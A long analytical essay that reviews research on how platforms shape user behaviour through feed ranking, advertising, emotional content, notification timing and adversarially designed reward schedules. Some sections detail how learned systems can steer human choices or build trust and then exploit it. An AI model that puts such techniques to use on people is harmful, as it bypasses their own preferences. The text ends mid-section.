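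A company's interests don't always conflict with its users' interests. Ursu found that ordering hotels by their estimated value to the traveler would benefit both travelers and the company. Advertising is a harder case. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports on an unusually long experiment in which Meta has shown no ads to a randomly chosen group of users since 2013. (The researchers worked on Meta's behalf in an antitrust case, though Meta did not fund the paper.) People who see the usual number of ads spend only 2.0 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.62 minutes less on Instagram than that group. Yet the researchers estimate that the ads harm the average Facebook user as much as a tax of 70 cents a day would, and a company that tracked only time spent would see little sign of that harm.

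A feed can score 100% on pull by serving a habit its users regret, because the platform infers what users value from what they do. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not establish how closely these inferred values match people's well-being.

### Changing the subject

Governments can also distract people instead of arguing with them. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, examined 43,757 posts found in leaked emails from the propaganda office of one Chinese district. Government employees had written the posts, often posing as ordinary citizens. In a random sample of 200, coders found none that argued with the government's critics, although journalists and most scholars had believed that such writers did so. About 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes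 to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% was uncontroversial praise or suggestions.

The employees might have sent the office only their most cheerful work. To check, King and colleagues collected another 167,977 posts from the social media accounts named in the emails. Cheerleading made up 51% of those posts and argument 6%.

The posts came in bursts, some of them just after unrest. On the day of riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the office circulated an email about the incident at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues estimate that the government as a whole produces about 448 million posts a year, and infer that the purpose is to draw attention away from events that could bring crowds onto the streets.

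People, not an optimizer, wrote the posts in this campaign under direction, and the researchers looked for signs of automation and found none. They inferred the aim of distraction from the posts' timing and content, and because they measured posts and not readers, they can't show how well the distraction worked. Cheerleading might also have changed some readers' mood or their opinion of the government. Still, an organization that wanted to prevent a behavior apparently chose to change the subject rather than argue. A feed can do this with less work, since changing one weight fills the screen with different posts without anyone having to write them.

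### Where the time goes

A diversion ratio is the share of time taken from one activity that goes to another. Goodman and colleagues estimated these ratios by offering randomly chosen users money to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram and tracking what they did on their phones. Offline activities received 39% of the time cut from Facebook and 29% of the time cut from Instagram, and other apps received the rest. Among the apps that replaced Facebook, games gained the most time, while Instagram and Snapchat together gained only about four minutes for each hour cut. This supports Meta's argument in the antitrust case that it competes with all kinds of leisure, not just similar social networks.

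A larger experiment found a smaller shift to offline activities. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election, in the same project that tested chronological feeds. They paid a random 27% to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate them for one week. Phone data showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. According to Northeastern University's account of the study, leaving Facebook added about nine minutes of offline time a day. Earlier deactivation studies, which asked people how they spent the time, had not made the shift to other apps clear.

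In one experiment, 29% of the time freed from Instagram went to offline activities, while in the other none did. Differences in design could explain this, since one paid people to cut back and the other removed an app entirely during a pandemic and a tense election. Phone records also don't show whether people spent their offline time walking or watching television.

People who deactivated Facebook for the full six weeks reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Because people spent so little of the freed time offline, Allcott and colleagues attribute these gains mostly to differences between the apps, not to more time away from the phone.

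Much of what one feed crowds out is time on other apps. Feeds as a group may still take a lot of time from the rest of life. Someone who gives up Instagram still has TikTok and YouTube on the same phone, so an experiment that removes one app can't show what people would do if all of them became less absorbing.

### Minutes people would rather not spend

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether users are happy to give this time to their phones by offering people ways to restrict their own future use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants were given a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day and usually could not be overridden immediately. They had no financial incentive to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained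 their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

That is hard to explain if people wanted all the time they were spending, because someone with no trouble stopping has no reason to pay for a lock. The researchers define a self-control problem as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance.

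A separate, randomly chosen group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. This suggests a habit, in which using the apps today increases the desire to use them later.

Habit multiplies the effect of weak self-control, and the experiment's results can be used to estimate roughly how much. A cut of 56 minutes led to a further cut of 19 minutes in the next period and 12 in the one after, so the effect shrank by a little over a third between those periods. If it kept shrinking at that rate, each minute of direct reduction would eventually produce about 1.9 minutes in total, and the 22-minute reduction from the limits would grow to about 42 minutes a day. The full economic model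 of Allcott and colleagues gives 48 minutes, or 31% of use. The model assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem, which is conservative, but it also assumes that demand is linear and that habits fade at a constant rate.

Participants varied widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later review of the experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, and the surveys walked them through setting limits, so a tool in a settings menu would probably have less effect. The data also predate much of the growth of short video.

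The 48 minutes can't be attributed to ranking in particular, because everyone in the experiment kept the same feeds. In Meta's experiment, people with ranked feeds stayed on the platforms longer, but nobody asked them to set limits in advance. They may have been glad to spend some of that extra time.

People may also use a platform more because its content is better, and they can overuse something they value a great deal. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Allcott and colleagues propose distinguishing features that make people want to allow themselves more time in the future from features that make people want to restrict it. Both raise use today, so minutes of use don't show which kind a feature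 is. If a company offered limits alongside a new feature, people should loosen their limits if the feature improved the content, and people who notice the problem should tighten theirs if the feature only made stopping harder.

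## Mood: emotional content and the responses it draws

Emotional posts may be one reason people stay on a feed longer than they would have chosen in advance. The usual account of how this happens has four steps:

1. People respond more to emotionally charged items, for example by clicking on them or replying.
2. A ranking system that predicts responses learns this and moves such items up.
3. People see more of these items, and their mood changes.
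4. The new mood changes what they do next, such as whether they keep scrolling.

Experiments support the first and third steps, though most of the effects are small. For the second step, there is good evidence that ranked feeds contain angrier posts but little direct evidence of the learning. The fourth step has hardly any support. A system can raise clicks through the first two steps alone, in which case a worse mood is a side effect.

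### Negative words in headlines

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, chose its headlines by A/B test. Editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests, which compared 53,699 headlines.

In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 1.39% of views led to a click, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views.

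The results for particular emotions did not all match the researchers' predictions. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, but words associated with fear lowered them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because others can see what they share.

Upworthy randomly assigned headlines to visitors, but editors chose the wording, and a darker headline often differed from the alternatives in other ways too. In one test, a headline about a rape at work and a boss's attempt to silence the victim had a click-through rate of 0.92%, while one asking readers to give 12 minutes to the troops had a rate of 0.21%. The first is more upsetting, but it also contains much more detail about the story. Across all the tests, a typical increase in length raised the odds of a click by about 4%, compared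 with 1.5% for a typical increase in the share of negative words. People may therefore click partly because of the information in a headline.

The tests recorded clicks, not feelings. As Robertson and colleagues acknowledge, a preference for negative headlines doesn't show that readers felt worse while reading them.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users. One set held the first ten tweets the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other held the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet. The results appear in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

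The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also made readers feel angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they thought platforms keep the rankings that bring users back and that pleasant feelings would do so.

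The audit measured what the ranking selected but didn't test why. The obvious explanation is that angry tweets got more of the responses that Twitter's system tried to predict, though some may have ranked high because they were about major news.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether ranking systems learn from individual users' responses. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), an account by one of the researchers, describes a browser extension that hid rude or hostile posts and comments from some of 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. Users can't respond to posts they don't see, so a system that learned quickly from each person's responses might have started sending them fewer hostile posts. But the platforms kept sending these users as much hostile content as they sent the control group. Six weeks may have been too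 short for a change, or the systems may learn mostly from other people's responses.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Ranked tweets as a whole scored slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, even though they made participants angrier. Ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so for political tweets, what raised use differed from what people said they wanted.

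### A week of altered Facebook feeds

In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) presents this as one of the company's tests of which content people find engaging.

Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one listed positive or negative word. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the person loaded the feed. In another group, the same happened to negative posts. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in participants' own posts.

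When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When they saw fewer negative posts, the negative share fell by 0.07 points and the positive share rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. The paper gives the smallest as 0.001, although its test statistic implies about 0.01. Participants wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the fall in positive words was about one word for every five people.

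A change in wording is weak evidence of a change in feeling, and nobody asked participants how they felt. Someone may write "congratulations" only because they saw a friend's wedding photos. People also adapt their tone to those around them. Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation alone can't explain why people who saw fewer positive posts used more negative words. They add that if people were reacting to their friends' news, bad news should have had a stronger effect than good news, but the effects were about equal. The first point rules out pure copying, but a person with no wedding to write about may complain about the traffic instead, without feeling any worse. The second relies on the assumption that bad news always gets a stronger reaction.

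The effect on how much people wrote was larger. Compared with the control groups, people wrote 3.3% fewer words when their feeds had fewer positive posts and 0.3% fewer when their feeds had fewer negative ones. By this measure, pleasant posts did more than unpleasant ones to keep people writing, the reverse of the pattern in Upworthy's headlines.

The journal later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* about the study. In it, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out when it collected the data.

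### Hostile posts moved up or down

A later experiment on X asked participants for consent and also asked how they felt. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the presidential election for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

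Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party's supporters or support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other it added about 11 flagged posts a day, taken from the feeds of participants on the same political side. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants reported how they felt on sliders that occasionally appeared in the feed.

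| Measure (0 to 100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |

This is much better evidence than word counts that a feed can change people's mood, because participants reported their own feelings and the two experiments produced opposite changes. About three quarters said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few probably guessed which answers the researchers expected.

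A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. But the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media during the previous week, when their feeds were altered. Imperfect memory or a scale with only five steps might therefore explain the result as easily as a mood that faded.

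The researchers compare the change in warmth toward the other party to about three years of change in American attitudes, but the estimate is imprecise. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval for the later measurement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Seven other political attitudes, including support for partisan violence, did not change significantly after correction for the number of tests.

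Meta's experiments with chronological feeds and like-minded sources found no effect on polarization. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), Quattrociocchi suggests that these results differ from those on X because changing how much hostility people see has a measurable effect, while changing how much they see of each political side often does little.

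### From mood to the next action

The experiment found no sign that the extra anger from seeing more hostile posts made people spend longer on X. Participants who saw more of these posts averaged 41.3 minutes a day, compared with 44.4 in their control group. Those who saw fewer also spent less time than their control group, 42.2 minutes compared with 46.8. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

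Removing hostile posts probably makes people use a platform less. In the experiment that ProMarket describes, hiding them cut time on Facebook by about 9%, close to the 10% difference on X. Across all three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version of the X experiment, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Some of this decline may not be due to the loss of hostility, since hiding posts also leaves people with less to read.

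People could also stay for hostile posts without being in an angry mood. ProMarket reports a separate experiment with 4,120 people in which those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, which the researchers attribute to curiosity. The researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts in a future task. The results were mixed, but participants wanted more money after seeing some toxic posts, so people may click on posts that leave them worse off.

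Whether people like a post may depend more on its subject than on its hostility. Before Piccardi and colleagues changed anyone's feed, participants liked 4.6% of the hostile political posts they viewed, 5.2% of the other political posts, and 4.3% of the posts that weren't about politics.

### When alarm is justified

An emotional response doesn't show that a system has bypassed someone's judgment. A person who reads a flood warning, becomes afraid and moves the car to higher ground has responded sensibly to evidence of danger. Robertson and colleagues mention that people may attend to bad news for a similar reason, because knowing about possible harm helps them avoid it. The finding that fear words lowered clicks fits this explanation poorly.

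A useful way to assess an emotional message is to ask whether the emotion fits the facts and whether the response would change if the facts did. Someone frightened by a flood warning should calm down on learning that it concerns another town. A companion chatbot that sounds hurt when someone says goodbye could make them feel guilty without telling them anything relevant to whether they should stay. Philosophers disagree about when such influence is manipulation.

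A feed's selection of posts can mislead even when each post is real and deserves the emotional response it gets. Suppose 5% of posts by a party's supporters are hostile, but a ranking system chooses posts that draw responses, so half of those on the screen are hostile. A reader who treats the screen as a typical sample will think hostility is ten times as common as it is. The posts reached the screen because they provoked emotion, but they affected the reader by changing a belief. This may explain part of the change in warmth toward the other party on X.

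The strongest evidence that rankings exploit responses people don't endorse is that Twitter users gave low ratings to the political tweets the platform's ranking selected. But asking people what they want doesn't necessarily produce a more considered feed. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by participants' stated wishes, anger fell and happiness rose. Hostility also fell, but almost entirely because the new selection contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The reranking drew on only about 20 tweets per person, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

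### Separating mood from information

A mood effect changes behavior through how an item makes a person feel, whatever the item says, while an information effect depends on what the person learns from it. The two lead to different predictions, at least in simple cases.

| Test | If mood explains the effect | If information explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure again the next day | Mostly gone | Mostly still there |
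| Measure an unrelated judgment or choice | It changes too | It stays the same |
| Present the same facts in calmer words | The effect shrinks | The effect remains |
| Tell people that the item was false | The effect lingers for a while | The effect largely disappears |

On X, most of the change in warmth toward the other party still appeared in the survey after the experiment. That suggests something more lasting than a passing mood, although a grudge can also outlast the anger that started it. Fading is also imperfect evidence of a mood, because beliefs fade too, as they did in the months after the chatbot conversations about policy. The survey measured seven other attitudes, all political, so it can't show whether a bad mood affected unrelated judgments.

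Upworthy's tests came closest to presenting the same facts in different words, since all the headlines in a test led to the same story. But the headlines often revealed different parts of that story. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, the mix of topics stayed almost the same, but two posts on the same topic can make very different claims. None of these experiments measured whether an item still had an effect after people were told it was false.

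Calmer wording would not completely separate the effect of mood from the effect of information, because tone can be informative. A neighbor's fury about a new bus timetable suggests that the change is serious, and a calm version of the neighbor's post would lose this signal along with the anger. As long as the signal and the anger both make people more likely to respond, any drop in responses to the calm version would be an upper limit on the effect of mood.

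## Timing: when a message or a reward arrives

A feed can influence people only while they are looking at it. A push notification reaches them at other times, because it appears on the phone's screen whatever they are doing. The company has to choose when to send it, and a message that someone ignores at ten in the morning may bring them back to the app at seven in the evening. Timing can also affect what people learn from experience. In a simple game, researchers got people to favor one of two equally rewarding options just by choosing when each option gave a reward.

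### Send now or wait

Many notifications, such as those about a colleague's work anniversary, can be delayed with little loss of value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn system that keeps a queue of such notifications for each user. Every few hours, the system either sends the top notification or puts it back in the queue, which lets it control when and how often it interrupts people.

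LinkedIn's earlier rule compared the chance that a user would visit soon after a notification with the chance that they would visit anyway. It sent the message if

$$\frac{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{send}) - P(\text{visit} \mid \text{wait})}{P(\text{visit} \mid \text{wait})} > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that staff tuned with A/B tests. Suppose $\tau$ is 10%. If a notification would raise one person's chance of visiting from 50% to 52%, the relative rise is 4% and the message waits. If it would raise another person's chance from 5% to 6%, the relative rise is 20% and the message goes out. The rule favors people who were unlikely to come on their own.

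A threshold is necessary because the benefits of a notification arrive quickly and many of its harms arrive late. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Should I send this notification?* that a system that counts only the immediate response will always send, even when the notification is poor, because nobody can open one that was never sent. But people who get too many dull notifications may learn to ignore them or switch them off. The team at Twitter therefore maximized the number of notifications a user would open now and in the future, with later ones counting for less, as in the formula for YouTube's recommender.

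The team used logs to estimate how a streak of opened or ignored notifications relates to a user's chance of opening the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak notification has a 2% chance of being opened, and that ignoring it would lower the user's chance of opening each of the next five from 10% to 9%. Sending it would gain 0.02 expected opens now and lose about 0.05 later, so waiting is better. The relationship may not be entirely causal, since someone who opens notifications only on weekends will produce streaks whatever the system does. The team had to guess what fraction was causal, and tried several guesses in a live test.

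A simpler way to represent the later harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes another LinkedIn system, whose reward is a weighted sum of visits and clicks minus a penalty for every notification sent. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later LinkedIn system that can also choose a badge on the app's icon instead of a push notification. In A/B tests against the companies' existing systems, the new systems produced slightly more activity with fewer notifications.

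| System | Change in notifications | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, messages that can wait (Yuan and colleagues) | −3.49% | +0.30% visits |
| LinkedIn, wider system (Prabhakar and colleagues) | −1.73% | +0.24% visits |
| Twitter, best learned version (O'Brien and colleagues) | −5.79% | +0.20% daily users |
| LinkedIn, 2025 (Ocejo and colleagues) | −1.68% | +0.72% visits |

The Twitter test also included a version that sent every notification up to the existing daily limit. It sent 16.78% more notifications than the existing system, and people opened a smaller share of them. But the number of daily users rose by 0.41%, twice the gain of the best learned version, and the number of people who kept notifications on did not change significantly over the 33 days of the test. A team that looked only at daily users would therefore have sent more notifications. The case for sending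 fewer depended on other metrics, such as the share of notifications people opened, and on harms that might take longer than a month to appear.

### Douyin's self-scheduling system

*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, which chooses, for each user, when it will next decide whether to send a notification. The Chinese company ByteDance has deployed it on its video app Douyin, which has over a billion users. Douyin's previous system planned each person's notifications before the day began. Another common approach is to check on every user at fixed intervals.

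Its training data score each moment $t$ by the return that followed:

$$R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \left( r_j^{+} - \lambda_n r_j^{-} \right)$$

The sum runs to the end of a period such as a day. The positive reward $r^{+}$ is 1 when the user becomes active and 0 at every other step, so a second visit that day adds nothing. The negative reward $r^{-}$ records whether the user has switched off notifications, and $\lambda_n$ weights it. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on random values of $\lambda_n$ between 0 and 1 so that staff can adjust the balance later without retraining.

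That range makes the penalty fairly mild. If switching notifications off counts as 1, the same as a visit, the system should never give up more than one active day to prevent one person from doing it, even though that person may then stay out of reach for months.

The system has three parts, which Zhang and colleagues call agents, and they run in a loop:

1. The planning agent sets the next time to consider the user, up to 24 hours ahead.
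2. When that time comes, a small filtering model screens out unpromising cases. This saves the much more expensive work of ranking all the messages the app could send.
3. The execution agent estimates the return from sending and from not sending, and on that basis either sends a message or holds back.
4. The planning agent sets a new time.

Events can also start the process early, for instance when a creator the user follows begins a live stream.

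The planning and execution agents are decision transformers, models that learn from logs which actions tended to precede which returns. In use, the model receives the user's situation and a desired return, and outputs an action to match. The planning agent estimates the probability that the wait should exceed each of 100 cutoffs, which are closer together where short waits are common. It does this instead of predicting a waiting time directly because an error of half an hour matters far more when the right wait is ten minutes than when it is ten hours. It then multiplies each probability by the distance from the previous cutoff and adds the results. With three cutoffs, at 1, 3 and 6 hours, and probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the wait would be 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.6, or 2.5 hours.

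Engineers also set two fixed limits. The system can't send a push notification for a set time after its last one, or for a set time after the user opens the app unprompted. These limits are meant to stop bursts of notifications if the planning goes wrong. They last only minutes, so the learned parts of the system determine nearly all of the spacing.

In a 14-day A/B test against Douyin's previous system, STEPS raised the number of days on which users were active by 0.2843% and lowered the number of users who switched notifications off by 1.9089%. The change to the planning agent alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain in activity and about half of the drop in users switching notifications off.

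Under the planning agent, the share of pushes that came within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 36%, while the share that came three to six hours later nearly tripled. Fewer users got more than 30 pushes in a day, and fewer got none. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra activity mainly to more requests passing the later checks. They don't report the total number of pushes, so some of the gain may have come from sending more pushes rather than from better timing.

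The execution agent also learned whom to message late in the day. Compared with the previous system, it became more likely to message people who normally used Douyin but had not opened it by evening, and less likely to message people who rarely used it. This makes sense for a system that earns its reward once per active day, because when a regular user has stayed away until nine o'clock, that day's reward is about to be lost. If the user comes back, the system earns the same reward whether they had forgotten about a video they wanted to watch or had decided to spend the evening without the app.

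### Whether users would have picked these times

Good timing can help the people who get the messages. A notification about a live stream is useless the next morning, and one about a work anniversary is easier to enjoy outside a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who wants many updates during a breaking news event and few on other days, which a fixed daily limit can't provide. The systems may have succeeded because they interrupted people less and at better moments. Fewer people switched notifications off, which is some evidence for this explanation. Switching them off takes a deliberate step, so it is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a click is.

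The evidence is weaker than it appears because the Douyin system was trained to lower the same metric that the company used to judge users' experience. The system could have learned which people never change their settings and interrupted them more. Nothing in the results suggests that it did, but the metric would look good either way. Few people turn notifications off, and many who are annoyed presumably just ignore them. At LinkedIn, users turned off 4.37% fewer kinds of notification under the 2022 system, and Yuan and colleagues attribute most of that drop to the system sending fewer notifications. Even if people were less annoyed, that would not show they were glad of the visits the system produced.

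An experiment could separate timing from volume by sending the same messages, in the same number, at either the learned times or random times. To find out whether the learned times serve users, researchers would need to ask people in advance when they want to hear from the app, and the next day whether they were glad they had opened it. Another group could set its own hours. If the learned times mostly fell within the hours people chose, that would strongly support the benign reading. That reading would be hard to maintain if the extra visits came mainly from hours people had ruled out, such as bedtime. Allcott and colleagues found, in studying time limits on social media, that what people choose a day ahead can differ considerably from what they do in the moment.

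### Twenty-five rewards for each option

In notification systems, timing is mixed with content, volume and whatever else the user is doing, so it is hard to tell how much timing can do alone. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, proposed a laboratory game that makes this easier. A person chooses between two options 100 times and sees after each choice whether it earned a reward. The designer wants the person to choose one option, the target, as often as possible, but must attach exactly 25 rewards to each option over the 100 rounds, and so controls only their timing. They compare the designer to a teacher who knows which guest lectures will be interesting and wants to spread them over the year so that students keep coming.

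An obvious plan is to put the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end. In simulations that used a standard learning algorithm in place of a person, the algorithm chose the target 55% of the time under this plan. A schedule fitted to the algorithm raised that to 64%, and one that also adjusted after each choice raised it to 70%. Schedules fitted to the wrong model of the learner did worse than the obvious plan, so a designer needs an accurate model of how people learn.

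Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, obtained such a model from data. Their method has three stages:

1. They trained a small recurrent neural network, one that carries a memory from each round to the next, to predict people's choices. The data came from 484 people who had played the game with ordinary schedules.
2. They froze that network and trained a second system, which they call the adversary, to play against it. In each round the adversary put a reward behind one option, both or neither. It scored a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. The software enforced the limit of 25.
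3. They had new people play against the trained adversary. The first network no longer made choices, but kept track of each person's history so that the adversary could react to it.

Training directly on people would have taken far too many rounds. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar at Twitter. They modeled users' responses from logs, then computed the sending policy that worked best in that model.

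The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target on 70% of rounds on average. If they had responded only to the total number of rewards on each side, they should have chosen it about half the time, though this benchmark did not come from a control group. They earned a cent for each reward, so they had some reason to look for the better option.

The trick works because people see only the result of the option they chose. Eight rounds, with two rewards for each option, are enough to show this. The sequence is invented, but it uses tactics that Dezfouli and colleagues found in their simulations.

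| Round | Reward behind target | Reward behind other | Person chooses | Person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Target | Reward |
| 2 | No | No | Target | Nothing |
| 3 | No | No | Other | Nothing |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Target | Reward |
| 5 | No | No | Target | Nothing |
| 6 | No | Yes | Target | Nothing |
| 7 | No | No | Other | Nothing |
| 8 | No | No | Target | Nothing |

Each option had a reward behind it in two of the eight rounds. But this person got a reward two of the six times they chose the target, and never got one from the other option. The schedule placed the other option's rewards in rounds 4 and 6, when the person was likely to choose the target. Round 4 is a good choice because people who try the other option and get nothing tend to go back to the target in the next round.

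The adversary also began with a run of rewards for choosing the target, then gave them less often once the person had settled on it, which saved rewards for later. When the person chose something else, it briefly rewarded the target more often. These tactics were specific to human learners. When the adversary trained on human data faced the standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time.

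Dezfouli and colleagues tested the same method on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It put more of the rare ones near the end, when people were more likely to make errors. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

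The other task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could give some to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, which aimed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, built with the same method, aimed to equalize the two players' earnings and left a smaller gap between them.

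### A pattern people wanted to follow

Dan and Loewenstein had proposed a competition between designers based on their game. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered an algorithm that was based on a hunch about psychology and used no neural network. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, so that an attentive player could work out the pattern. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. The algorithm released the other option's rewards when the player was probably following the pattern, or held them until the end.

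The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, although the two experiments had different participants. It beat every other entry. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), a paper on the competition's results, nevertheless concludes that designs using quantitative models were the most successful. The disagreement may arise because the competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for schedules that reacted to the player.

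Players didn't benefit from following the pattern. They earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could have expected from choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28, while the rest earned 24.6. Many of the other option's rewards came in the final rounds, when only people who were still trying both options could find them.

### True experience and false expectations

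Every reward and failure these players saw was real. The simplest explanation for their choices is that they came to expect less from the other option. If so, the schedules influenced their choices by changing their beliefs, even though nobody offered them a claim or an argument. A feed that overrepresents hostile posts can mislead its readers in the same way.

Players could truthfully say that the other option had rarely produced a reward, and even that it produced fewer rewards when they chose it, because the schedule reacted to their choices and moved the rewards elsewhere. Their mistake would have been to conclude that the option was worse and that sticking with it wouldn't help. Under the rules, a designer who still has ten rewards to place with ten rounds left must assign one to that option in every round. In this sense, the schedule did give players "a false estimate of reality", as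 Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say.

But the players may not have been acting on an estimate of the odds. A reward can strengthen a habit without changing what a person would say about them. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that their players may have enjoyed the regular pattern for its own sake, or liked the sense of control it gave them. They didn't ask players what they expected, and Dezfouli and colleagues report no ratings of expectations either, so the experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

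The three tasks probably differ in this respect. In the investment game, early repayments gave people good evidence that their partner was generous, and their continued investing is hard to explain without some belief about the partner. In the shape task, someone who pressed the key at the wrong moment hadn't decided that pressing was right. They may have expected another common shape, but fatigue or a lapse of attention would produce the same error. That task is the best candidate for influence that bypasses belief, though the effect was only about two extra errors in 350 rounds.

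During the two-option game, researchers could ask players how often they think each option gives a reward, and let them bet on their answers. They could also tell some players that both options have 25 rewards, or show everyone what the option they didn't choose would have given. If players prefer the target because of a false expectation, telling or showing them this should greatly weaken the preference. If the preference persisted, habit or a taste for patterns would be the better explanation.

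Outside the laboratory, people have more information than a sequence of smiling and frowning faces, and they can ask a friend or stop playing. Still, a company that runs a notification system has logs of past responses, a model of its users and control over timing. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people who open several good notifications in a row may come to trust the next one. That trust is reasonable if the notifications stay good, but a system could also learn to build trust with a few excellent messages and then exploit it with poor ones, much as the adversary did with its partner's money. An auditor could not detect this from any single message and would need the whole schedule, including the messages the system held back.

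## Friction: making one choice easier than another

Friction is the time, steps or effort a choice requires, and a company can often set it separately for each option. When the next episode starts automatically, viewers have to act to stop watching but not to continue. When the cancel button is several pages away, staying subscribed is easier than leaving.

### Ten seconds of effort

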